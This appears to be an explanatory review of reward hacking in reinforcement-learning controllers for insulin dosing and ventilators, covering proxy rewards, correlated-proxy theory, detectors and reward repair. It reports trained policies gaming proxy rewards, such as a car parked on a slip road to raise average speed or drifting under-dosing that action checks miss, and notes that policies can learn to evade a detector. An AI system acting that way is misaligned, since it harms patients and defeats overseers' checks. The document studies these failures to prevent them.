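Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, an Atari game and insulin dosing. They trained policies on each proxy, then scored them on a second reward, which they call the true reward. Their main experiment varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward.

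In four of those five cases the fall was sudden. One traffic proxy rewarded the average speed of all cars, although the true aim was short journeys. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped the car permanently on the slip road, which raised the average speed but meant that the people in that car never arrived. No one could have predicted this from the smaller networks' results.

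Making the controller more capable in other ways had similar effects. Finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infection, which gave the pandemic controller better information, also tended to lower the true reward slightly. So a manufacturer that fits a better sensor or a stronger algorithm may need to validate the device again, even if the reward is unchanged.

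For four of the nine proxies, greater capability caused no drop in the true reward, and in one version of the Atari game the more capable agents did well on both the proxy and true rewards. In the insulin task the true reward did drop, but without a sudden change in behaviour.

### Health risk or cost: which aim is "true"?

In the insulin experiment, the controller chose a new dose every five minutes, based on the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses. The proxy reward was health risk, calculated from glucose. The true reward was the patient's expected cost, made up of insulin at $0.32 a unit and emergency visits for hypoglycaemia at $1,350 each. Larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia further but used more insulin, which raised the total cost. One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,219 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have used more than that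 many extra units for every visit they prevented.

By the usual medical standard, the controller that "hacked" its reward was better for the patient. Pan and colleagues justify their choice of objective by noting that a poorer patient may prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest. Their summary table makes this less clear, because it lists the objective of the insulin task as minimising health risk.

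*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same task but swapped the roles, making cost the proxy and health the true reward. Most later work, including *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), has kept this version. A reference to "the insulin experiment" is ambiguous unless it names the paper, which matters because the two papers differ on which controller failed.

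Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, print both formulas, which they credit to Pan and colleagues. For a glucose reading *b* in mg/dL and an insulin dose *u*, the two rewards at each five-minute step are:

$$R_{\text{health}} = -10\left[3.5506\left((\ln b)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right)\right]^2 - 10u$$

$$R_{\text{cost}} = -0.32u - \begin{cases} 0.128 & \text{if } b < 70 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

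Both subtract a further ten trillion if the patient dies. The 0.128 is the price of ten emergency visits spread over a year of five-minute steps. Working the formulas through for a few readings, and leaving out the charge for insulin, gives these penalties per step:

| Blood glucose | Health penalty (points) | Cost penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mg/dL | 84 | $0.13 |
| 60 mg/dL | 38 | $0.13 |
| 140 mg/dL | 0 | $0 |
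| 300 mg/dL | 30 | $0 |
| 500 mg/dL | 82 | $0 |

The cost formula adds no cost for high glucose, however high, unless the patient dies. The cheapest policy is therefore to give just enough insulin to keep the patient alive. This policy would serve patients badly even if they cared only about money, since very high glucose also puts people in hospital. The "true" reward in the 2022 experiment also has a scope error.

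In these papers, the "true" reward is only the one the experimenters use for the final score, and none of them consulted patients. The cost formula doesn't record who pays, so it could represent a patient struggling to afford insulin or an insurer trying to spend less on that patient. Only the first could count as part of the patient's welfare. A sensible default is to treat health as the true aim and include cost when the patient asks for it, because a designer who puts cost directly into the reward makes that choice for every patient who uses the device.

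### A definition of reward hacking

A proxy can fail even when it is correlated with the true aim. Pan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks the proxy and true rewards were clearly positively correlated, even for policies that hacked the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues built on this observation to define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward in the situations that a baseline policy, π₀, produces. In medicine, the baseline would be existing care.

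In symbols, let *R* be the true reward and R̃ the proxy. A "situation" is a pair (*s*, *a*) of a patient state and an action, and μ₀ describes how much of the time the baseline spends in each one, with later steps counting for less. *J*(π, *R*) is the average of *R* over the situations that policy π produces, and σ is a standard deviation under the baseline. R̃ is an *r*-correlated proxy if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a) - J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

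This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The proxy is hackable if some policy that does as well as possible on it does worse than the baseline on the true reward:

$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_0,R) \quad \text{for some} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi,\tilde R)$$

The first condition excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as one given directly for harm. The second uses existing care as the threshold, so a policy that improves on that care but falls short of ideal does not count as hacking. Where existing care is poor, even a mediocre controller can meet this threshold.

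Insulin cost can meet the first condition because both scores penalise hypoglycaemia and insulin use. The cost formula does not penalise high glucose, but this makes little difference under a competent controller, which seldom lets glucose stay very high for long. It starts to matter when optimisation produces a policy that saves money by using less insulin and letting glucose stay high.

### The scores in simulation

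The baseline in Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin task was a neural network trained to imitate a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. This type of controller extends the proportional rule from the oxygen example by also responding to how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. The researchers then trained policies on the cost proxy, with and without penalties for deviating from the baseline, and scored them all on health. The table gives the median score of five training runs, in thousands of points, using the best penalty strength of each type. Scores closer to zero are better.

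| Controller | True (health) reward, thousands |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |
| Cost proxy, penalty on unusual situations | −47.6 |
| Baseline | −72.6 |
| Cost proxy, penalty on unusual actions | −74.8 |
| Cost proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |

With no penalty, optimising cost made the patient's score about eight times worse than the baseline. Suppose each score is the sum of the health formula above over 5,760 five-minute steps, or 20 days, the run length that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use. The baseline would then lose about 13 points per step, and the unpenalised policy would lose 104, which is the loss the formula gives for a steady glucose of roughly 590 mg/dL.

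These numbers don't measure how often devices in use behave this way. Laidlaw and colleagues say they tuned their training settings to make sure that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied, which is a fair way to test a remedy. The simulation also includes nobody who could intervene. A real patient at 590 mg/dL would be ill, and they or a nurse would probably have taken over from the pump long before day 20. Harms that build up without symptoms wouldn't prompt anyone to intervene, and a simulator that scores only glucose and insulin can't show them.

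The final evaluation in these studies also relies on a model. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates part of its reward from a simple two-hour glucose forecast and evaluates safety with a fuller simulator. Separating the two is useful, but it doesn't show how closely real patients resemble the simulator.

### Why small dose changes add up

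Developers often keep a learned policy close to a trusted one by penalising actions that differ from what the trusted policy would do in the same patient state. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 combinations of penalty formula and strength on the insulin task, and none beat the baseline.

Small dosing errors can add up because glucose carries over from one step to the next. Suppose a patient needs 0.08 units of insulin every five minutes and one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. A policy that gives 0.07 units leaves glucose 0.5 mg/dL too high with each dose, an error that hardly any check on individual doses would flag. After a day of 288 doses, the patient is 2.9 units short and, if nothing else corrects it, their glucose is 144 mg/dL higher. Laidlaw and colleagues plot a policy of this sort, whose doses look much like the baseline's while the patient's typical glucose is far outside the healthy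 range.

They also prove that this is a general weakness. In their counterexample, put in medical terms, a patient in a good state may slip into a bad one and never return. The probability of slipping might be 1% per step under the baseline policy and 2% under the new one. The two policies choose the same action at least 98% of the time, so a penalty on actions barely changes. But with the discount of 0.99 used in the insulin experiments, the patient spends about a third more time in the bad state under the new policy. For almost any penalty based on actions alone, they can construct a case in which the penalised score improves while the true reward falls.

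The penalty that worked compares how often each policy puts the patient in each situation. It is large when a policy spends time in situations that the baseline rarely reaches, so a steady drift towards 500 mg/dL is penalised heavily even if each dose looks ordinary. The policy trained this way closed about 86% of the gap between the baseline and a policy trained directly on health.

The IntelliLung team limited the AI's actions by removing combinations of ventilator settings that clinicians had never used. This is a sensible precaution, but a patient can still gradually deteriorate through a series of settings that each appear in the records.

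### The guarantee and its assumptions

Laidlaw and colleagues support the penalty on unusual situations with a theorem. It gives a minimum for the true reward of any policy π compared with the baseline. Let *G* be the policy's gain in true reward over the baseline, counted in baseline standard deviations, and let G̃ be its gain in proxy reward, counted the same way. Then:

$$G \ge \frac{\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}}{r}$$

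The left side is the true improvement, which nobody can measure directly. On the right is the improvement in the proxy, minus an allowance for how far the policy has moved from existing care. The distance *D* is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two policies' mixes of situations:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

The allowance is zero when the new policy produces the same mix of situations as the old one, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends time in situations the old one seldom reached. Suppose *r* = 0.8 and, for simplicity, situations differ only in whether glucose is above 300 mg/dL. If this happens 1% of the time under the old policy and 2% under the new one, the allowance is 0.06 standard deviations, so almost any gain in the proxy rules out harm. If it happens 20% of the time under the new policy, the allowance is 1.15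 standard deviations, and a smaller gain in the proxy does not rule out harm.

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the baseline. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for then has variance 1 − *r*². When the mix of situations changes, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the shift in the average of that part to at most the square-root term.

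The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the baseline, and the designer must know the strength of that correlation, *r*, to set the penalty. Estimating *r* requires scoring at least some existing care by the true reward, which for a real patient means deciding what welfare is and measuring it. The new policy must also avoid any situation that never occurs under the baseline, so the guarantee does not cover a new kind of treatment. The guarantee applies only to an average over patients and time, so a policy could meet it while making a small group of patients worse off.

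The theorem guarantees that a policy which truly maximises the penalised score will do no worse than the baseline, but it does not guarantee improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the right-hand side can never rise above zero.

Training only approximates the theory. Of the seven strengths tested for the successful penalty, three beat the baseline and four did worse. The strongest penalty scored −113.3, even though the theory never calls for a stronger one, so the shortfall probably comes from the training method or its estimate of the divergence. The best strength was chosen by looking at the true reward, which a hospital can't do. The score of −47.6 is therefore what the method can achieve with the right setting, and a developer who had to guess the setting could easily end up with something worse than existing care.

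Keeping a controller close to existing care also preserves the mistakes in that care. A ventilator controller trained before the ARDS Network trial, with a penalty for leaving the usual range of situations, would have been pushed towards large breaths, which the trial found killed more patients than smaller ones.

### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

Another approach is to let training run and inspect the result. Pan and colleagues set this up as a detection task, in which a detector uses a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, to classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic. Their detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measure how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same state. They then take the average or the range of those differences.

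The test covered 74 policies from the traffic and pandemic tasks. One researcher labelled them by their true reward, and the team dropped any that were ambiguous, which will have made detection easier. The accuracy measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad policy a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

The detectors' scores depended heavily on the task. In the pandemic task, a detector based on the average difference (measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence) scored 45%, slightly worse than guessing, while one based on the range of differences scored 88%. On the traffic proxy with the wrong scope, the average-based detector did better, scoring 75% against 57%. Every reported detector scored below 60% on at least one task. A hospital would not know which detector to trust unless it knew in advance what kind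 of error the reward contained.

Pan and colleagues did not test the detectors on insulin. The detectors may well work poorly there, because they compare actions, and the policy that under-doses by a hundredth of a unit takes almost the same actions as a trusted one. A detector for insulin should probably compare the glucose levels that the two policies produce. Pan and colleagues also point out that building the detector into training puts pressure on the policy to find behaviour that the detector misses.

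### Repairing or rewriting the reward

Penalties and detectors leave the faulty reward in place. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method meant to repair that reward, again with cost as the proxy and health as the true aim. The method adds a learned correction to the designer's reward. It trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a reference policy, and a person judges which of two resulting records is better. The method then adjusts the correction to agree with these judgements and repeats the cycle.

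Two extra terms limit how the method changes the original reward. The first discourages changes where the reward already ranked a pair of records correctly. The second applies where the ranking was wrong, and favours lowering the reward for the worse record over raising it for the better one. Without the second term, the correction tends to overvalue whatever the reference policy does. In the insulin task, the method outperformed every alternative tested, including penalties of the kind Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. The reference policy in this task was too weak for those penalties.

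The answers came from the true reward formula with some random error added, so no clinician took part. Each round of the insulin task used 1,521 comparisons, mostly between stretches of glucose record nearly a week long. At one minute per comparison, a specialist would need about 25 hours for each round. A repaired reward can also fail again. When the team kept training an insulin policy for much longer than during the repair, its true reward got worse. They advise training for about as long as during the repair, which in a medical device would make training time part of the safety specification.

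The 2026 paper by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues starts earlier, when someone has only a written description of what they want. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they choose a few measurable features. The method then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, uses a language model to judge which outcome better fits the description, and calculates weights from those judgements. It does this without running the simulator, which would matter for equipment that is dangerous to experiment with.

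They tested the method on both insulin rewards by measuring how closely the new reward's ranking of 500 simulated records agreed with the original formula's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Given a realistic description of the health aim, the method scored 0.85, while a language model that wrote the reward directly from the same description scored 0.27. For the cost aim, the scores were 0.89 and 0.79. A more detailed description of the health aim did not improve direct writing, which scored 0.21. The method reproduced the cost aim about as faithfully as the health aim, so it depends entirely on someone having described the right aim.

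High agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 500 records came from policies at various stages of training on the original formula, so they contain none of the behaviour that training on the new reward would produce. Insulin cost can agree with health under ordinary control and still lead to disaster once a policy optimises it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train policies on their new rewards, because training each policy takes a lot of computing. Nobody will know whether these rewards are hackable until someone trains such policies and tracks the simulated patient's glucose.

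## Building and checking a reward for a ventilator

In the insulin experiments, researchers could run a trained policy and see what happened to the simulated patient. Developers of ventilator policies mostly work from hospital records, which don't show how a patient would have done on other settings. But anyone can check a reward before training starts by working through its formula. This reveals faults in the rewards of DeepVent and IntelliLung, two systems whose developers set out to improve on earlier rewards.

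### Three published rewards

VentAI (2021) chooses tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2 every four hours for a patient's first 72 hours on the ventilator. Each setting has seven levels, which gives 343 combinations. VentAI's developers trained it on records from a Boston hospital. It receives a single reward at the end, +100 if the patient survived or −100 if the patient died.

Survival is a weak training signal, though few people would object to it as an aim. Up to 18 decisions share a single score, and the ventilator may have had little to do with the result. One patient who died was a 46-year-old man with end-stage kidney disease, and every setting his doctors chose counts towards his score of −100. Doctors also give the most oxygen to the sickest patients, so high FiO2 is associated with death in the records even where it helped. VentAI chose an FiO2 above 55% about 60% less often than clinicians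 did. That may be good practice or it may come from confusing cause and effect, and the reward can't be used to tell which. A survivor also scores +100 whether the ventilator was needed for three days or three months. VentAI's developers suggest that a reward that included the risk of lung injury would be tied more closely to the settings.

In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues kept survival at 90 days as DeepVent's final reward, scored as +1 or −1. They added a smaller reward at every four-hour step for changes in the patient's condition, measured with a modified APACHE II, a score that adds up how far vital signs and blood tests are from healthy values. They rightly took FiO2 and breathing rate out of the score, because an agent could otherwise earn reward by choosing normal-looking settings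 for a patient who needed extra oxygen. But the remaining items (temperature, blood pressure, heart rate, blood acidity, sodium, potassium, creatinine, white cells and consciousness) don't measure oxygen or strain on the lungs.

DeepVent's discount causes a larger problem. Kondrup and colleagues tried several values and chose γ = 0.75, so a reward 24 hours away counts for 18% of an immediate one. In a full 72-hour episode, the final reward comes 17 steps after the first decision and counts for 0.75%. The 2-point difference between survival and death is then worth 0.015, less than a change of 2% of the severity score's range in the next four hours. The stated aim is survival at 90 days, but at the start of treatment the reward mostly concerns the next day, which Pan and colleagues would call a wrong scope.

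IntelliLung (2025) chooses six settings every hour. Its reward at each step has three terms:

$$r_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[x_{i,t}\ \text{in safe range}]}{\sum_i w_i} \;-\; 1 \;+\; w_{\text{vfd}}\,\frac{\text{VFD}}{T}$$

The first term, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the weighted share of the patient's readings that are in a safe range. The second is a penalty of 1 for every step the patient spends on the ventilator. The third is the patient's ventilator-free days as a fraction of the period *T*, multiplied by a weight.

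The charge is meant to stop the agent from prolonging ventilation. Without it, an hour with 90% of readings in range would add 0.9 to the total, so an agent could collect 21.6 points a day by leaving a recovered patient on the ventilator. The charge keeps the sum of the first two terms at or below zero.

The team calculates the free days once the outcome is known and adds the third term to every hour of the record. They also tried adding it only at the end, but the result then depended heavily on the term's weight. A large weight made it dominate the range term, and a small one gave the early hours hardly any credit for the outcome.

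*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, by Yousuf, Li and colleagues, is a later version that the team published in March 2026. Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, describes its reward under the same title. The range term covers seven readings: blood pH, blood pressure, heart rate, carbon dioxide and three measures of oxygen. Clinicians from several hospitals agreed the ranges and weights by the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The count of ventilator-free days is zero if the patient dies and stops if staff have to put the breathing tube back, so taking the tube out too early adds little to the reward.

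| | VentAI | DeepVent | IntelliLung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Length of a step | 4 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Outcome rewarded | Survival | Survival at 90 days | Ventilator-free days |
| Reward along the way | None | Change in severity score | Share of readings in range, minus 1 |
| Counts long ventilation as a cost | No | No | Yes |

### Ranking patient courses

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues propose a simple test of a reward. The designer writes down a few complete sequences of events that almost anyone would rank the same way, calculates the total reward of each, and checks whether the totals give the same ranking. For a car, a crash should score below staying parked, and staying parked below a safe arrival.

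For a ventilator, survival after a long illness should score above an early death. Take IntelliLung's formula with no discount, four-hour steps, a free-day weight of 1 and half of all readings in range. One patient dies on the ventilator after 2 steps. Another needs it for 150 steps, or 25 days, and survives with 3 of 28 days free. Their totals are:

$$\text{death: } 2 \times (0.5 - 1 + 0) = -1$$

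$$\text{survival: } 150 \times \left(0.5 - 1 + \tfrac{3}{28}\right) \approx -59$$

The early death scores higher because the hourly penalty stopped when that patient died, while the survivor went on accruing it for 25 days. The survivor would score higher only if the weight exceeded about 4.6.

Those figures are illustrative, so the team needs to repeat the test with its own. The 2025 paper uses one-hour steps and a discount of 0.99. According to Papernotes, the later version uses a weight of 0.5 and a period of 30 days. The table applies these values to four courses, listed from best to worst as most people would rank them. The last column shows the scores after two changes to the formula, explained below.

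| Course | Readings in range | Score | Score after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive, off the ventilator after 2 days | 90% | 14.0 | −5.1 |
| Alive, off the ventilator after 7 days | 90% | 23.1 | −17.7 |
| Alive, off the ventilator after 25 days | 50% | −41.6 | −91.4 |
| Dead after 8 hours | 50% | −3.9 | −146.0 |

The formula gets two comparisons wrong. The early death still scores higher than the long illness, and a week on the ventilator now scores higher than two days. Even with every reading out of range, the early death would score −7.7, which is higher than the 2025 paper's estimate of −8.8 for the average score of clinicians' care.

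The week scores higher than the two days because the free-day term is added every hour. With 90% of readings in range, each hour on the ventilator subtracts 0.1 from the total but adds up to 0.5 for free days, so this patient's total keeps rising until about day 7. The team saw this risk but argued that the free-day term falls to zero as ventilation approaches the maximum period, which removes the incentive to prolong it. For this patient, the term falls too slowly to remove that incentive during the first week.

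Adjusting the weight won't solve both problems. A weight above 2.8 would rank the 25-day survivor above the early death, but the week would still rank above the two days.

Two other changes do restore the order. The first raises the hourly penalty from 1 to 1.5, so that no hour on the ventilator can add to the total. The second continues the 1.5 penalty after a patient dies, for every hour left in the 30 days. Nobody has trained a policy on this version. Its weakness is that a death on day 29, scored from the start of treatment, gets almost the same total as survival after 30 days of ventilation, because the discount shrinks all rewards and penalties that late.

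All of this is calculated from the formula, so it doesn't show how the trained policy behaves. The policy can only choose among available settings, and perhaps none of them leads to a quick death or a needless week of ventilation. The team also has some evidence of what the algorithm learned. In the 2025 paper, courses to which the algorithm gave a higher estimated value tended to have more readings in range (correlation 0.37) and to be shorter (−0.33). The correlation with length is only partly reassuring, because death also shortens a course. The later version checked this better by comparing estimated values with free days, which are zero for patients who die. Papernotes reports a correlation of 0.56. This suggests that higher estimates broadly go with better outcomes, but the algorithm could still misjudge early deaths, which may be too few to affect the overall correlation.

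A shorter test is enough for DeepVent's formula, which should give a lower reward when the patient gets sicker. As printed, the reward at each step is the new severity score minus the old one. A higher score means a sicker patient, so the formula rewards deterioration. Kondrup and colleagues describe the reward as encouraging improvement, so this may be a misprint. Anyone who reuses the formula should check the sign in the code.

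Even with the sign corrected, the discount leaves a smaller fault. Suppose a patient's score improves by 10% of its range in one step and worsens by the same amount in the next. The patient is back where they started, but the total is 0.10 − 0.75 × 0.10 = +0.025, so a brief improvement scores better than a steady condition.

### What ventilator-free days hide

Ventilator-free days combine survival and speed of recovery in one number, so they determine how much faster survivors must recover to offset an extra death. Suppose 31% of patients die, as in the ARDS Network's small-breath group, and each survivor spends 8 of the 28 days on the ventilator. With deaths counted as zero, the average is 0.69 × 20 = 13.8 free days. If one more patient in every 100 dies, the average drops to 13.6, but getting the remaining survivors off the ventilator seven hours sooner brings it back to 13.8. The measure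 therefore treats one extra death per 100 patients as offset by seven fewer hours of ventilation for each survivor. Hardly anyone would accept that tradeoff, but a designer can adopt the measure without calculating it.

The count also gives survivors who need the ventilator beyond the period the same zero as patients who die. This is worse in a reward than in a trial, because the controller still has to treat patients who pass the limit. In IntelliLung, a patient on day 30 has no ventilator-free days left to gain. From then on, the formula doesn't distinguish survival from death, and every hour with a reading out of range lowers the total, so the score is higher the sooner ventilation ends, even if it ends because the patient dies. Patients in the team's records averaged about 100 hours on the ventilator, so few would have come near the limit, but those who did would have been among the sickest.

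Combining free days with a range term brings back the problem from the ARDS Network trial, where large breaths improved early oxygenation but led to two fewer free days for the same time on the ventilator. At a weight of 0.5 over 30 days, two free days are worth about 0.033 per hour. Roughly speaking, large breaths would outscore small ones if they kept an extra 4% of the weighted readings in range. This could easily happen, because three of IntelliLung's seven readings measure oxygen and none measures how far the lungs stretch.

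A designer could give death a separate penalty, set high enough that an early death always scores badly. Making the penalty smaller for later deaths would be a value judgement. A patient who dies after three weeks has lived longer than one who dies on day 2 but may have suffered much more, and some patients would prefer the shorter course. The designer would still have to decide what to reward during treatment. *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, an appendix to a published ventilator study, bases that part of its reward on relative changes in how efficiently the lungs clear carbon dioxide and in the ratio of arterial oxygen pressure to FiO2. In the ARDS Network trial, that ratio was better with the more harmful setting.

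None of these rewards includes breathlessness, sedation, later disability or the patient's wishes, so a person still has to watch for those.

### Five rewards in one simulator

Calculation shows which courses a reward favours, but not how an algorithm trained on it will behave. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, Chang and Kuo (2026) trained seven algorithms on five versions of a reward and ran the trained algorithms in a simulator built from hospital records. To predict the next hour, the simulator finds the 100 most similar moments in the records, keeps those where clinicians chose the same settings as the algorithm, and uses what happened to those patients. If none of the 100 match, it labels the action anomalous and ends the run.

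The agent sets FiO2 and the breathing rate. Its standard reward adds at most 1 per hour for vital signs in range and subtracts 1 for each hour that passes, much like IntelliLung's. It subtracts more for sudden changes in the patient or the settings. At the end, the agent gets +10 if the patient has spent six hours in a row meeting the criteria for removing the breathing tube and −10 otherwise, with a further −10 for an anomalous action. Each of the other versions changed one part of this reward.

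| Change to the reward | Main effect |
|---|---|
| No penalty for abrupt changes of setting | Slightly better results for two algorithms |
| No reward along the way | Patients met the criteria sooner with some algorithms |
| Final reward raised from 10 to 100 | Several algorithms met the criteria sooner, but with more anomalous actions and fewer patients meeting them |
| No final reward | More varied choices of settings |

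The larger final reward produced the most useful result for a designer. For the sickest patients, one algorithm cut the average time to meet the criteria from 17.2 to 16.0 hours. But agents more often did things that no clinician had done for a similar patient, and fewer patients met the criteria at all. Chang and Kuo call this a trade-off between aggressive treatment and safety. The penalty for an anomalous action had stayed at 10, so it probably mattered less next to a final reward of 100. If a designer expresses a safety limit as a penalty, changing another part of the reward later also changes how strict the limit is.

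The standard reward also fails a check that ranks courses of treatment by total reward. For a very sick patient who has two of three vital signs in range but never meets the criteria, the reward is −40 over 120 hours plus −10 at the end, a total of −50. An anomalous action in the first hour ends the run with a total of about −20. An agent treating a patient who is unlikely to recover would therefore score better by doing something no clinician had done.

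The benchmark can't show which reward is best for patients. Simulated patients never die, and meeting the criteria is a proxy for breathing safely without the tube. The simulator tracks only heart rate, breathing rate and SpO2, so it wouldn't detect harm from overstretched lungs.

### Admissible rewards

A reward with several terms needs a weight for each. According to Papernotes, the IntelliLung team chose the free-day weight in its later version by multi-objective optimisation, which looks for the best compromise between free days and readings in range. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use past care to narrow the choice. They call a reward admissible if it passes two tests. Let *V* be the total reward that a policy is estimated to earn. The tests are:

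$$\frac{1}{\Delta_c} \le \frac{V_{\text{clinicians}}}{V_{\text{policy}}} \le \Delta_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{lower}} \ge (1 - \Delta_e)\,V_{\text{policy}}$$

In the first test, for consistency, the designer trains the best policy for the proposed reward and compares its score with that of the clinicians in the records. If experienced clinicians score very badly, the designer has probably left out something the clinicians were taking into account. The second test checks whether the records contain enough evidence to judge the new policy. *V*lower, a cautious estimate of the policy's score from the bottom of its confidence range, must not fall too far below the main estimate.

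When a proposed reward fails, the method searches for the nearest set of weights that passes. Prasad and colleagues tried it on the decision to take patients off the ventilator, with penalties for more than 48 hours of ventilation, for putting the tube back, and for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. They set Δc at 1.8, which let the policy score up to 1.8 times as much as the clinicians, and Δe at 0.4, which required the cautious estimate to be at least 60% of the main one. Starting from a reward that penalised only duration, the method moved to weights of 0.72 for duration and 0.14 for each of the other two penalties. This would have been a useful correction for a designer who had forgotten the risks of stopping ventilation too early.

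The second test was harder to satisfy in practice. The duration-only policy differed so much from past care that the test set of 3,883 admissions held only 8 patients' worth of evidence about it. The corrected weights raised this to 14, so a hospital may have very little evidence about a policy even when its reward is admissible.

Like penalties for departing from existing care, the method also carries over clinicians' habits. The accepted weights clustered where the reward favours keeping patients on the ventilator for longer, which Prasad and colleagues attribute to clinicians' caution. Their records covered only patients successfully discharged from hospital, so no death could count against any reward. Comparing a reward with past care is therefore a good way to identify doubts about it, but not a sound basis for approving it.

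Their printed formula contains an error that a course ranking would catch. The duration term should penalise time after 48 hours, but as printed it gives a positive reward for nearly every hour before 48 and nothing afterwards. Their code and DeepVent's may well be correct, but the formulas printed in two of these papers don't match their descriptions, and a hospital that built a controller from the printed formulas would reproduce both errors.

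### Limits outside the reward

A controller can trade any term in its reward for another. If a harm should never be traded, the designer needs to set a limit that the reward cannot override.

The simplest safeguard is a hard limit on each setting, which separate software enforces whatever the policy recommends. This prevents a single extreme setting, such as a breath of 15 ml/kg, but not a dangerous combination of settings that are each acceptable, such as a low tidal volume with low FiO2. The limit can also be wrong. IntelliLung allows tidal volumes from 3 to 12 ml/kg, and 12 is the volume at which more patients died in the ARDS Network trial. A limit that is too tight also does harm. A cap of 60% on FiO2 would protect most patients from too much oxygen, but it could kill a patient with failing lungs who needs 100%. A badly chosen limit is a misspecified objective, with the added danger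 that no amount of reward can outweigh it.

Restricting the policy to recorded settings, as IntelliLung's discrete version does, excludes combinations that no clinician has used. But the cut from 26,880 combinations to 1,870 overstates the protection. According to Papernotes, in the later version the records alone reduced the choices to 53.6% of the total. The further cut to 6.9% came about because a ventilator needs no pressure setting when it delivers a fixed volume, and no volume setting when it delivers a fixed pressure. The restriction also applies to the records as a whole, so a combination that suited one patient remains available for every other. The IntelliLung team says that unsafe combinations can remain if clinicians used them, and plans to add limits from ventilation guidelines.

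Chang and Kuo's rule is stricter because it compares each action with what clinicians did for similar patients, so it can reject a setting that was right for someone else. But their 368,169 training examples cover a tiny part of about 50 trillion possible observations, so the rule will sometimes reject a good treatment for a rare condition. If software blocks an action for this reason, it should alert a clinician and not just substitute a more common setting.

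Conservative value estimates address a different error. Most of these algorithms estimate a Q-value, the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*, and choose the action with the highest one. Where records are sparse the estimates are noisy, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the training error:

$$\alpha\left[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{recorded}})\right]$$

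The first part lowers the estimates for all actions, especially the highest ones, and the second brings the estimate for the clinician's actual choice back up. An action therefore needs support in the records to get the highest estimate, and α sets how much support.

Kondrup and colleagues compared DeepVent, which uses this penalty, with an algorithm that does not. The other algorithm often recommended tidal volumes above 15 ml/kg, and its estimates exceeded 1, the highest score any patient could get. DeepVent mostly chose 5 to 7.5 ml/kg. So a reward based on survival did not by itself prevent dangerous recommendations.

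Conservatism also preserves clinicians' habits. DeepVent mostly chose a PEEP of 0 to 5 cmH2O, as the clinicians in its records had. VentAI, trained on the same hospital's database with a survival reward, chose a PEEP below 5 about 27% less often than clinicians did and chose 5 to 9 more often. The two teams selected patients differently, which may explain some of the gap, but no one could have predicted either choice from knowing only that both systems aim at survival. Raising α pulls a policy further towards past care and lowers its estimated score, but does not correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

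*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* presents a related approach, ConformalDQN, which combines Q-learning with conformal prediction, a way of attaching calibrated confidence to a model's output. The policy uses that confidence when choosing a setting. This should reduce risky choices in unfamiliar situations, but the policy's predictions of reward can be confident and correct even when the reward omits the patient's pain.

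Constrained learning puts a limit on harm over time, where a hard bound limits one setting at one moment. The designer defines a cost *C*, such as hours with plateau pressure above 30 cmH2O, and a budget *d*:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here *J*R is the expected total reward and *J*C the expected total cost. A common method subtracts λ(*J*C − *d*) from the reward and adjusts λ during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the budget and lowering it when the policy is within it. An ordinary penalty has a fixed weight, which is how a tenfold final reward could weaken the safety penalty in Chang and Kuo's benchmark. With this method, λ rises until the policy meets the budget.

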